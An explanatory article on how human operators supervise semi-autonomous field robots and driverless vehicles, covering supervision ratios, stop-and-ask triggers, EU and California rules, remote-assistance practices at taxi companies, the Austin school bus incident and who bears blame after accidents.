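# Human supervision of semi-autonomous field robots: how many robots per operator, and when to intervene

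## What does a person who supervises field robots do?

A field robot is a mobile machine that works outdoors or in another unprepared place, where people, animals and obstacles can appear unexpectedly. Examples include weeding machines, driverless tractors, mine haul trucks, delivery robots, drones and driverless taxis. The robot steers itself most of the time, while a person called the operator supervises it on site or remotely. The operator answers the robot's requests for help, stops it when necessary and gets it moving again. Many operators supervise several robots at once, and the supervision ratio is the number of robots per operator on duty.

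These machines are usually called semi-autonomous. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), a safety standard, covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machines but excludes work on public roads, so a weeding robot and a driverless taxi come under different rules even where their operators do similar work. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, cite several researchers who consider a human supervisor necessary at any level of autonomy because every system will make a mistake at some point. Having one person supervise several robots saves labour and, in dangerous places, reduces the number of people who have to be nearby.

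The operator learns what a robot needs through reports, which are messages from the robot that an operator must look at or answer. A trigger is a stated condition that makes the robot stop or ask, or makes the operator step in. Kilter's *Fault code from machine* lists the messages from one company's field-spraying robot, and most of them have nothing to do with obstacles. Strong wind pauses the robot, and so does a sensor reading outside its permitted range. The robot resumes by itself once all the readings are acceptable again, but if the halt lasts too long, an operator has to start it manually. Other messages require physical work, such as when the herbicide tank is low, the generator has run out of fuel, or the front bumper has hit something. When the robot finishes its route, the suggested action is "Maybe take it to another field?"

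The FarmDroid FD20, which sows and weeds, has a safety wire around it. According to Future Farming's *Robot*, tripping the wire stops the machine and sends a message, and someone must then reset it manually. Someone also has to refill tanks on site, so a farm needs a person within reach of its robots even if staff in a distant office handle the robots' requests for input.

### One request from start to finish

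A typical request comes when a weeding robot moving down a row detects a low, dark shape between the plants and its software cannot tell whether it is a clod of earth, a dropped jacket or an animal lying still. This example is pieced together from what makers of driverless tractors and taxis have published.

Rooijakkers, a trainer at the manufacturer AgXeed, describes how the company's driverless tractor, the AgBot, responds to obstacles. A laser scanner on top detects objects some way off, and the tractor brakes gently. If the object moves away within several seconds, the tractor carries on without anyone needing to know. If the object stays put and the system does not recognise it, the tractor comes to a slow halt and applies its parking brake, with the engine still running. Pressing an emergency button or touching the bumper stalls the engine and brakes the tractor to an abrupt stop.

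Some machines alert the operator earlier. Sabanto's driverless tractors divide the space ahead into three zones, and an object in the farthest one produces only a notice that the vehicle may soon pause, according to Sabanto's *Warning*. Sabanto's *Error* states that an object in either of the nearer zones stops the vehicle and pauses its mission. After such a stop, Sabanto advises redrawing the route with a hole around the object so that later passes avoid it.

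The weeding robot is now in a safe stop, the state a robot reaches by itself when it cannot continue. Road rules call this a minimal risk condition. In a vegetable field, standing still with the brake on is usually enough. On a freeway, stopping in the traffic lane would create a new danger. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of several company replies to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, gives pulling off the freeway as an example of what a driverless truck does if nobody answers its request. In both settings, the machine has to be safe before the operator acts, because the operator may be busy with another robot.

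The robot then sends the operator a report with pictures of the scene, which may also include a plan. Motional's reply to Markey describes a driverless taxi that stops at an unusual traffic control and sends its remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed way through, which they can approve or replace. The weeding robot's operator has to work out which robot sent the report, where it is and what it has met, then decide whether it should drive on, go round, or stay put while someone walks over to look. Each of these decisions is an intervention, which means any operator action that changes what the robot does, from a yes or no answer to a stop command.

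The robot pulls no weeds while it waits, but the wait can be short if somebody is ready. When Deere launched its driverless 8R tractor, it described a process in which several people independently review the images from a stopped machine and restart it if they all agree that nothing is in the way. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* reports that this takes about 23 seconds. The farmer hears about the stop only if the obstacle might be real.

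The supervisor's answer, say "drive on", is based on a picture that is already some seconds or minutes old. A farm worker may since have walked up to see why the robot has stopped, so the robot has to check its surroundings again before it moves. Motional's taxis do this when they are about to carry out the remote agent's advice, and they stay where they are if there is an object in the planned path. In an example from Waymo's reply to Markey, a taxi delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, then went on once the road was clear. Both examples come from driverless taxis, but a field robot needs the second check for the same reason. When the path is clear, the weeding robot releases its brake and goes back to work.

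### Watching, answering and driving

In the event above, the robot noticed the problem and the operator waited for a message. Other ways of dividing this work make very different demands on the operator's attention.

An operator can watch robots continuously and step in without being asked. Carbon Robotics, which makes laser weeders, sells this as a service for the driverless tractors that pull them. GeekWire's *Carbon Robotics unveils AutoTractor, a self-driving platform to boost productivity on farms* describes a control centre in Richland, Washington, where trained staff monitor tractors on distant farms and take control if an irrigation line or an animal turns up in the field. The company's chief executive, Paul Mikesell, said the service matters commercially because a farmer who expects eight hours of work and finds that the tractor stopped after 45 minutes has lost most of a shift.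 In AgriTechTomorrow's *Carbon Robotics Introduces the First and Only Tractor Autonomy Solution* (2025), the company promises fewer stoppages because its operators can intervene at once, but it gives no figures to support this.

An operator who watches robots continuously must notice problems without being prompted to look at the right screen at the right moment, and an uneventful hour takes as much attention as a busy one. However, the operator may see trouble that a robot has missed. Clearpath Robotics requires a trained operator to monitor its unmanned ground vehicles whenever they navigate autonomously, and to use a wireless emergency stop to prevent damage.

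Other operators answer only when asked. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote staff for its driverless taxis do not follow particular vehicles. They respond to requests, and the vehicle's software can use or reject their advice. According to the company's reply to Markey, the system passes each request to a free agent with the right training, though the car usually resolves the matter before the agent has answered. The question may be as simple as whether the car is clean or as involved as how to get round an obstacle. The agent then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. Remote assistance means giving advice or approval from a distance while the robot still controls its own movement.

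This spares the operator from watching continuously, but interrupts them repeatedly with scenes they have never seen before. It also makes supervision depend more on the triggers, because if a robot fails to detect that it is in trouble, it sends no request and no one is watching to notice.

Remote driving is direct control of the robot's steering, speed or brakes from a distance. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its driverless taxis allow this only when every other kind of help has failed. The operator may take over only at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and the car may then go no faster than 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to travel to it. Aurora designed its trucks so that no one can drive them remotely.

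A remote driver can attend to only one robot during a manoeuvre, and knows only what its cameras and other sensors show. Wong and Seet describe a rescue-robot competition in which an operator did not realise that the robot's camera was pointing off-centre, which someone standing beside the robot would have seen. The robot hit things more often, and the team wasted more than half of its run.

Real operations mix these arrangements. Carbon Robotics' staff watch first and take control if necessary, while Tesla's staff normally work through a queue of requests. A robot can also change arrangements between plots. In the scheme described in Naïo's *Augmented Autonomy*, a technician inspects the farm and approves zones where a weeding robot may work with nobody in the field. Where risks remain, the robot switches to a supervised mode. Naïo's *End of commercialisation and support of the Orio and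 Jo robots* (2026) withdraws those two models from sale, so they have no future in this scheme. The law may also give the operator duties under any of these arrangements.

### Measuring the work: an invented fleet

The remaining terms describe how supervising robots uses an operator's time, and they are easier to follow with numbers. The example here is a fleet of weeding robots on a vegetable farm, with the fleet and its round figures invented for illustration. The robots work a 10-hour day. Each runs for 30 minutes on average between requests, and each request takes the operator 2 minutes. The operator steps in only when a robot asks.

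Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In the invented fleet, it is 30 minutes and ends when the robot stops. Neglect time can also end without anyone receiving a report, for example when a robot drifts a few centimetres off its row and keeps moving, cutting crop plants.

Interaction time is how long an operator needs to handle one robot's problem, including the time to understand the scene. Here it is 2 minutes. Wong and Seet point out that each time operators switch robots, they have to spend effort finding out what the new one is doing. Deere's 23 seconds covers a narrower task, since the reviewers judge only whether the pictures show a real obstacle.

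Utilisation is the share of working time that an operator spends on reports. A hypothetical robot works for 30 minutes, then stands still for 2 while the operator deals with its report. If the operator always answers at once, the robot completes nearly 19 of these 32-minute cycles in a 600-minute day. Its reports take up a little under 38 minutes of the operator's time, a utilisation of about 6%. A person paid to look after one such robot would have very little to do, which explains much of the interest in assigning more robots to each operator.

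A false alarm is a report about a situation that the robot could safely have handled alone. In *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, Miller (2023) reports that Deere's tractors kept stopping for birds, which appeared in front of the cameras more often than the company had expected. Deere's engineers created an image category called "floaters" and set the tractor to keep driving when it sees them, assuming the birds will fly away. To handle the remaining unnecessary stops, the company bought SparkAI, whose staff look at the images and restart the tractor without disturbing the farmer. The new category prevents false alarms, whereas SparkAI only transfers them from the farmer to its staff, who must still spend time on them.

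If ten invented robots each get immediate answers, they send about 188 reports a day, which take up six and a quarter of the operator's ten hours. Suppose the farm makes the triggers more sensitive, perhaps after a near miss with a dog, and each robot asks for help every 15 minutes. The ten robots would then send about 353 reports a day, but at 2 minutes each, an operator who never takes a break can answer only 300. Buying ten more robots and keeping the original triggers would have much the same effect, with about 375 reports a day.

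In practice the total would be lower, because a robot waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but it also stands idle instead of weeding. The operator could keep the robots moving by spending about a minute and a half on each report, which would mean looking at each picture less carefully. Wong and Seet write that overloaded people tend to accept the first plan that seems workable or drop some of their tasks, occasionally including important ones.

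A farm therefore has to choose the number of robots per operator and the sensitivity of their triggers together, because both affect how many reports arrive in a day and so how long the operator can spend on each. Fan-out, an estimate of the most robots one operator can serve, is based on the same two quantities, neglect time and interaction time. Fewer false alarms would reduce the operator's workload. If half of the invented fleet's reports were false alarms and better software removed them all, each robot would run for about an hour between requests, and ten robots would occupy the operator for a little over three hours a day. False alarms are difficult to remove safely, however, because the trigger that stops a robot for a bird may also be the one that stops it for a child.

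## Who is responsible for what, the operator or the robot?

Responsibility for a field robot has four parts: detecting a problem, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and answering for any harm. The driver of an ordinary tractor does the first three alone, but a semi-autonomous robot and its operator may share them. When a weeding robot detects a dark shape and stops, the operator decides that the shape is a clod of earth, and the robot drives over it. If the shape was a fawn, the operator misidentified it, the manufacturer supplied a detector that could not tell a fawn from a clod, and the farm decided how many robots the operator had to supervise.

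The division depends on whether the operator watches the robots continuously, answers their requests or drives them from a distance.

| Part | Operator watches | Operator answers requests | Operator drives remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Robot and operator | Robot alone | Mainly the operator, through the robot's cameras |
| Deciding | Robot, until the operator steps in | Operator advises, and the software accepts or rejects the advice | Operator |
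| Carrying out | Robot, unless the operator takes over | Robot | Operator, within limits set in the software |
| Answering for harm | Operator for overlooking a visible problem, manufacturer for a poor detector | Operator for a wrong answer, manufacturer for a request that the robot never sent | Operator for bad driving, manufacturer or owner for a bad picture or connection |

The last row lists the likely complaints after an accident, and the law may settle them differently. Product safety law mainly binds manufacturers, workplace safety law binds employers, and traffic law binds drivers. The same weeding robot can therefore be legal in one place and illegal in another, as the rules in the European Union and California show.

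### What the European Union requires of the machine

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell autonomous mobile machines in the European Union will have to give the operator a way to supervise them, where relevant. Until then, a 2006 directive applies. The new requirement is in Annex III, section 3.2.4, of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and the start date is in Article 54, which the EU corrected in July 2023. The regulation's word for the operator is "supervisor", a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery.

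The rules cover machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. They exclude ordinary road vehicles and farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor regulation, but not the machinery mounted on those tractors. A purpose-built weeding robot would normally fall under section 3.2.4, while a driverless tractor might not and a driverless taxi would not.

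The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, its movement and whether it is safely positioned. It must also alert the supervisor when an unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs them has arisen or is about to arise. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch the screen all day, which makes the alert very important. The alert is difficult to design because the manufacturer has to provide for situations that nobody foresaw.

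The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and while the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

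For the weeding robot in front of the dark shape, "drive on" is a start command and "stay put" is a stop command, but "go round it on the left" is not clearly either. A manufacturer could argue that a new route is part of planning the job, not supervision. The operator could instead steer the robot round the obstacle by remote control, but would then count as a driver under the regulation. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. Remote assistance as taxi companies practise it, with staff drawing suggested paths for a vehicle, does not fit easily into section 3.2.4.

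Read literally, the section also requires the supervisor to be able to see the machine when stopping it as well as when starting it, so a robot with a broken camera would not respond to a remote stop. A sensible design would treat the loss of the picture as a loss of the supervisory function and halt the robot automatically, but the section does not say this explicitly.

Section 3.3 requires the robot's control system to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor has given an order, such as a start command. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a zone with a protected perimeter, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both. The regulation also lists systems with "self-evolving behaviour" for special conformity assessment if they use machine learning to perform a safety function. The machine therefore has to do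 most of the detecting, and the manufacturer has to show that it can.

The regulation defines the supervisor as a responsible person, but section 3.2.4 sets requirements for what the manufacturer builds and gives the supervisor no duties. The penalties that member states must set apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. Member states may add rules to protect workers who use the machines, and courts will decide injury claims under other laws. An accident investigator can still check whether the robot met the section's requirements. If it never sent an alert, or gave the supervisor incomplete information, the manufacturer has failed to meet a requirement, whatever the supervisor did next.

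### Why California wants a person at the controls

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. The rule dates from 1977, according to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* traces it to accidents in which tractors rolled over or workers jumped off moving machines.

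The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the operator may control the machine from a position on it other than the driver's seat, but must stay within 10 feet (about 3 metres) of the controls and be able to see the path and anybody nearby. The machine may then travel at no more than 2 mph (about 3 km/h). One person close to the machine must notice, decide and act, even if the machine can do these things itself.

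Manufacturers have twice asked California to let operators be away from automated machines. In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers proposed allowing this if the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions, which would have left the manufacturer to write the safety conditions. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board refused in May 2019 and gave its reasons in *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2019). Cal/OSHA, which enforces the rules, had visited two sites with relevant technology and concluded that very little data existed to establish a safety record.

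Monarch Tractor, a Californian manufacturer, came back in December 2021 with detailed conditions, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*. The technology would first work for 500 hours or a year with a person on the tractor. It would then work for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site. The tractor would alert that operator to every obstacle. A single close call would block progress to the next stage. The tractor would also need emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear, and would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

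Cal/OSHA replied that there were still too few data to show that such a tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Statistics support its caution. If a machine completes 1,000 hours without an incident, its true rate could still be as high as one incident in about 333 hours, at the 95% confidence level. That is about one incident every 33 working days on a farm that works 10-hour days. Records from many tractors would narrow the range, but collecting them requires permission to run the tractors.

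The board's staff wanted an advisory committee to discuss the subject, but the board voted four to three in June 2022 to turn Monarch down. Several members also objected that a trial already under way had left out farmworkers' unions, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. Cal/OSHA had granted Monarch a temporary exemption for the trial, and the board told its staff to follow its results.

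According to Agri-Pulse, a 2024 Cal/OSHA memo allowed farms to use driverless machines, but only when no workers are in the zone of danger, which in practice means an empty field. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, explained to The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees is not a place of employment, so it lies outside Cal/OSHA's authority. She thought this was consistent with the use of six robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night in a vineyard near Hopland, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her view.

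Under this approach, somebody still has to make sure the field stays empty. In California, a lawful weeding operation could become unlawful if a farm worker walks over to the robot, even though the robot has stopped and is about to request permission to move.

By the end of August 2026, the state had not published a formal proposal to change the rule. The advisory committee that the board ordered in November 2024 had met only three times, most recently in August 2025. Monarch, whose trial was supposed to provide the evidence, laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that Monarch's collapse made no difference, because unions wanted data from Californian farms and the existing rule prevents anyone from collecting it. The two worker organisations the newspaper asked did not reply, so only the growers'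 account of the deadlock is public.

Miiller's point about the rule is reasonable, but some of the evidence can be gathered without putting a driverless tractor among workers. A farm could keep an operator at the controls and record each time that person had to brake because the tractor had not. This would test how well the tractor detects people while the operator remains responsible for the outcome. The first stage of Monarch's proposal was close to this.

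### What taxi companies say about control

Operators of driverless taxis and trucks work farther from their vehicles than California's farm rule would allow. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies whether remote staff could change a vehicle's path. Six of them (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) replied that staff give advice, while the vehicle's software keeps control and can reject that advice.

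Interiano, writing for Aurora, compared the work to a dispatcher passing information to a truck driver. According to May Mobility's reply, its staff may approve a manoeuvre that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and the software can then reject, adjust or delay it. Staff therefore authorise manoeuvres that the software does not approve on its own. Zoox told Markey that its taxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the staff member giving it had been looking at an out-of-date picture.

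Tesla is the exception. Its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at the low speeds already described, and can also nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, but the car's software has to grant access first. In its reply, Tesla describes its remote staff as "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" when a car has asked for help, a broader duty than the other companies describe. The reply mentions limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection, but contains no general statement that the car may reject advice.

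Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in its reply that nobody has used it outside training. The company does not count it as remote driving, but a critic might well do so, since a person would choose when the car moves and in which direction.

All of this comes from companies describing their own products to a senator who was investigating them. The letters contain no figures on how often a vehicle has rejected advice or how often it was right to do so, so the claim that the software acts as a check on the operator describes a design rather than a measured result.

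### The school bus in Austin

An event on 12 January 2026 tested the claim. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on a road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The first vehicle to stop for it, as Texas law requires, was an empty Waymo taxi approaching from the opposite direction.

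The taxi then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during that stop, one of them behind the taxi.

The NTSB labels its account preliminary and has not published a probable cause. Similar events had already occurred. The Austin school district had reported several since the start of the school year, the US road safety regulator had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo had announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

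*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is critical of the industry, cites the event as a reason to doubt that vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Two of its questions are whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an old picture. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain much. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. Waymo reports delays of a fraction of a second for its American centres, and the stop arms were still out when the taxi drove past. The report's third question, why the taxi followed the advice, is harder to answer.

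Waymo's software was in control throughout, in the sense the company uses in its letter. No human touched the steering or the brakes. The taxi detected the bus, stopped correctly and carried out the final manoeuvre, but the agent supplied one word that determined what the taxi did.

### What a power to reject advice is worth

A robot can reject an operator's advice when it has good independent evidence on the same point, such as when its sensors detect a cyclist in the path the operator proposed.

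The school bus question was different, because the taxi could have recognised a wrong answer only if it already had the information it was requesting. Suppose, for illustration, that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, and that a car's software estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active. After a "No", the estimate falls to 1%. If it had started at 90%, a "No" would still lower it to about 8%. The estimate would have to start above 99% for the signals to remain more likely active than not, and at that level the software would have little reason to consult an agent.

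The power to reject is still useful, because a designer can decide how certain a car must be before it moves. An 8% chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high. If the car must be at least 99.9% sure that the signals are off, one "No" is not enough in either case, and the car has to wait or ask someone else. A second "No" from an agent who judges independently lowers the 8% to below 0.1%. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether Waymo's software weighs answers this way or simply acts on them.

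Two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, so a second opinion is worth less in practice than in the calculation. It also doubles the work. Deere nevertheless uses several reviewers for its driverless tractor. On a farm, the delay means losing some weeding time. There is more reason to hurry when a taxi is stopped in a traffic lane, but none when it is waiting for a school bus, because everybody else is supposed to wait too.

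Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions before an agent answers. The questions left for the agent are likely to include more of the cases in which the software is unsure, which is also when the software is least able to check the agent's reply. A high rate of successful rejections in general driving would therefore prove little about questions like the one in Austin.

The weeding robot's second check before it moves will detect a person who has just arrived, but not the fawn if the robot could not tell it from a clod of earth the first time. In a safer design, the robot would not drive over anything it cannot identify, whatever the operator replies. It would go round the object or wait until someone has walked over to look. This design is also easier to reconcile with the European Union's requirement that the machine's safety functions keep working when a supervisor gives an order.

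### Who takes the blame

After an accident, the operator is easy to identify. All seven companies that replied to Markey keep records of what their remote staff do, and Aurora links each session to an individual user account. No comparable record identifies one person who chose how a question was worded, how sensitive a trigger was or how many robots were on a screen.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, even though they had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the blame protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

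The companies' letters show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the person involved, but dismisses staff if the problem continues or is serious enough. Both measures may protect the public from careless work, but they also treat the mistake as the agent's responsibility. If several agents would misread the same picture, retraining one of them does not fix the cause. Aurora says it looks more widely at why an error occurred and can change its tools or procedures as a result.

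In Austin, the public consequences have so far fallen on the company. The regulator is examining the vehicles, Waymo announced the recall, and the NTSB has named Waymo and the school district as parties to its investigation. The event also fits Elish's argument imperfectly, because the agent had a great deal of influence over the outcome. The mistake was largely the agent's if the flashing lights and stop arms were plainly visible on the agent's screen, but Waymo shares responsibility if the picture cut them off or the tool encouraged a quick reply.

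Her argument fits better when an operator has ten screens to watch and one robot drifts off its row without sending a report. The drift is visible on one of the screens, so in that sense the operator could have noticed it. But unlike a manager reviewing the recording afterwards, the operator did not know which screen to look at.

Those who favour making a named person responsible reply that the alternative may be worse. If nobody is responsible for a robot, the manufacturer can blame the farm's settings, the farm can blame the manufacturer's detector, and no one has the job of stopping work when something looks wrong. An operator who will be held responsible for an accident has a reason to refuse a robot with a known fault. California's farm rule takes this approach furthest. It largely avoids Elish's objection, because an operator within reach of the controls can stop the machine, but it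 gives up most of the labour saving the robot was meant to provide.

California is taking a more flexible approach on its roads. A law signed on 30 September 2026 will regulate where remote drivers of autonomous vehicles work and how they are licensed, mostly from July 2028 (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). It also places duties on the manufacturers that hold the permits. A law can therefore name a qualified human and still hold the company accountable. If it did only the first, the company would have less reason to improve its vehicles.

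Assigning a specific duty to the operator is fair only if the operator could have carried it out. The operator must have received a report of the problem or had a realistic chance of noticing it, and must also have had a picture that showed what mattered, enough time to study it and a command that would have prevented the harm. If any of these was missing, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the robot or organised the work.

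With the more sensitive triggers, the ten robots in the invented weeding fleet would need more answers than one operator has time to give. The farm could name that operator in the safety plan and make them answerable for every reply, but it would still have set the workload that left them too little time.

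## What should make a robot stop and ask, or an operator step in?

A farm can spare that operator many reports by deciding in advance how its robots should respond to different events. Some events should stop a robot immediately, without a question to anyone. Others call for a stop and a question, or only for a message while the robot keeps working. The operator needs triggers too, for problems that a robot has missed. For the weeding robot, the list might look like this:

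| Event | What the robot does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| A person enters the danger zone, the bumper touches something, a safety sensor fails, or the robot reaches the edge of its permitted area | Stops at once | Finds out why before allowing a restart |
| The robot meets an unclear object or a blocked row, or needs a manoeuvre outside its approved behaviour | Stops and asks | Answers, or sends someone to look |
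| The weeding slowly gets worse, or small errors repeat | Keeps working and reports | Reads the report within a set time and decides whether to stop the robot |
| The robot's status signal goes missing, a bystander phones, or several robots develop the same fault | Possibly nothing | Stops the robots or sends someone, without waiting for a request |

### Stopping without asking

Cal/OSHA wrote stop triggers in August 2021 for the trial of Monarch's driverless tractor. Berg (2022) reproduces the conditions in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*. If the tractor detected a person 16 to 33 feet away (5 to 10 metres) in its direction of travel, it had to give an audible and visible warning. If the person was 7 to 16 feet away in any direction, it had to start braking. It had to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (about 2 metres), whatever implement it was using. Its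 top speed was 5 km/h.

According to Berg, the tractor also stops if conditions such as dust or fog make its sensors fail, or if it loses its satellite position. A tilt sensor warns the operator of dangerous ground and shuts the tractor off before it rolls over. A camera stops the tractor when someone comes within about a metre of the power take-off, the spinning shaft that drives implements.

Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, summarises the 2018 edition of ISO's safety standard for automated farm machines, which ISO replaced in 2024. Under its principles, a machine must stay inside its working area, check that its hazard zone is clear before each movement, and give an alarm and enter a safe state if an obstacle appears there. The 2018 edition set no specific benchmarks, so distances had to come from other sources. Monarch's 7-foot zone suits a slow tractor,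 which takes about 1.5 seconds to cover that distance at 5 km/h. A machine at 20 km/h would cover it in under 0.4 seconds and would need a much larger zone.

None of these stops can wait for an operator's answer. At full speed, the Monarch tractor closes the gap from 16 feet to 7 feet in about two seconds. Deere's human reviewers take about 23 seconds to clear a stopped tractor, and a machine that kept rolling at 5 km/h for that long would travel 32 metres. A faster connection would help very little, because most of the delay is the time a person needs to look and decide. Waymo told Markey that the median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while a complete answer takes seconds. Waymo does not design its requests for help to avoid collisions. If one of its cars detects that a collision has happened, it pulls over whether or not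 an agent confirms it.

Deere's tractor also makes this decision on board. According to John Deere, its software takes about 100 milliseconds to judge whether the ground in an image is safe to drive over. Miller reports that the video processor then sends the stop request straight to the tractor. At 5 km/h, a machine moves about 14 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, and it travels further while braking.

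Restarting allows more time for human judgement than stopping does. In Monarch's trial, if a field worker pressed an emergency button or the tractor made an emergency stop by itself, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before it could move again. This protects a worker lying outside the cameras' view, but somebody has to walk to the machine each time. The AgBot restarts automatically once an object has moved away. This takes much less work and is probably adequate when the object was a bird, but it would be reckless after a bumper has hit something.

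### When stopping is dangerous

A robot's safe stop has to suit the place where it happens. Robotics 24/7's *John Deere unveils fully autonomous tractor CES 2022* reports that, in a field, Deere does not have to worry about another vehicle running into the back of its tractor. Stopping is riskier in other places.

A machine stopped on a slope needs a brake that can hold its weight and ground its tyres can grip. Deere's tractor weighs about 18 tonnes and could slide on wet grass even with its wheels locked. A tilt trigger must therefore act while the machine still has room to stop safely. At one of Monarch's two trial vineyards, Cal/OSHA avoided the problem by banning autonomous operation on the sloping ground.

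Waiting for an answer on a road crossing can be more dangerous than whatever made the robot ask. A delivery robot that meets an unfamiliar object halfway across should move to the nearest kerb, if the way is clear, and ask from there. It still has to stop for a person in front of it, but it should leave the road as soon as that person has passed. It would be better for the robot to check that it can reach the other side before it sets off, and to ask then if it can't confirm this. Cal/OSHA did not allow Monarch's tractors to cross public roads.

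Fast roads need a similar exception, so Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if nobody answers, and Waymo built its tool for moving stopped cars onto the shoulder.

A drone with rotors that stops in flight to wait for an answer has to keep its motors running to hover, which uses up the battery. For example, a drone with 12 minutes of power that needs 5 minutes to reach a landing place, including a reserve, can wait for at most 7 minutes. After that it has to leave, even if the operator is about to reply. Its request should include a deadline for the answer, so that the operator can deal with it before a request from a robot that is standing safely in a field.

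### Stopping to ask

It makes sense for a robot to stop and ask when it can wait safely and a person is likely to have information that its software lacks. ISO's 2024 standard defines an obstacle as an object or ground condition that could cause or suffer harm on contact with the machine. This includes trees, rocks, people, animals and a ditch that rain has washed across a row. A camera image may not show whether contact would be harmful, since a tall weed and a steel post wrapped in weeds can look very similar.

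John Deere says its app alerts the farmer if the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical problem, and lets the farmer watch live video. Michael Porter, who works on marketing Deere's large tractors, told AgriNews (2025) that the farmer can then instruct the tractor to go round the obstacle and carry on. Deere's current product description does not mention the human reviewers included in Vision Systems Design's account of the original launch. A farm that buys the tractor should therefore ask who receives the first alert, because that determines how much of the farmer's day the alerts will interrupt.

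A trigger based on approved behaviour is easier to define than one based on unclear objects, because the robot can compare its plan with a written rule. May Mobility's taxis ask before making a manoeuvre that isn't pre-approved. A similar rule could require the weeding robot to get approval before it reverses more than a metre, leaves its row or drives over a hose.

A robot can sometimes ask for help without stopping. Waymo's cars send requests about ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and they keep driving while they wait. A weeding robot moving at half a metre per second takes 20 seconds to reach an object 10 metres ahead. If it asked as soon as it saw the object, an answer might arrive before it had to stop. It would still need to stop by itself if nobody replied in time.

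The questions a robot asks its operator should change as its software improves. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at Motional concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Motional told Markey that the share has fallen to about 6% since its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. We can't tell from these shares whether the total number of requests fell. If requests about everything else had stayed constant, those about stationary obstacles would have dropped by more than 99%. A farm robot that has learned to steer around irrigation pipes should also stop asking about them. When a remote answer is not enough, Motional leaves the car where it is and may send staff to it.

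### When asking is worth the cost

Asking takes time, so a robot should not do it for every small doubt. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that harm will result if the robot goes on alone.
- *C* is the cost of that harm.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the operator's time and the work the robot loses while it waits.
- *h* is the chance that the operator catches the hazard when there is one.

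If the robot goes on alone, the average cost is *pC*. If it asks, it always pays *c*, and harm still occurs when there is a hazard and the operator misses it. The average cost of asking is therefore *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*C*. Asking is cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*C* < *pC*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *h*)*C* from both sides leaves *c* < *phC*, so the robot should ask when

*p* > *c* / (*hC*)

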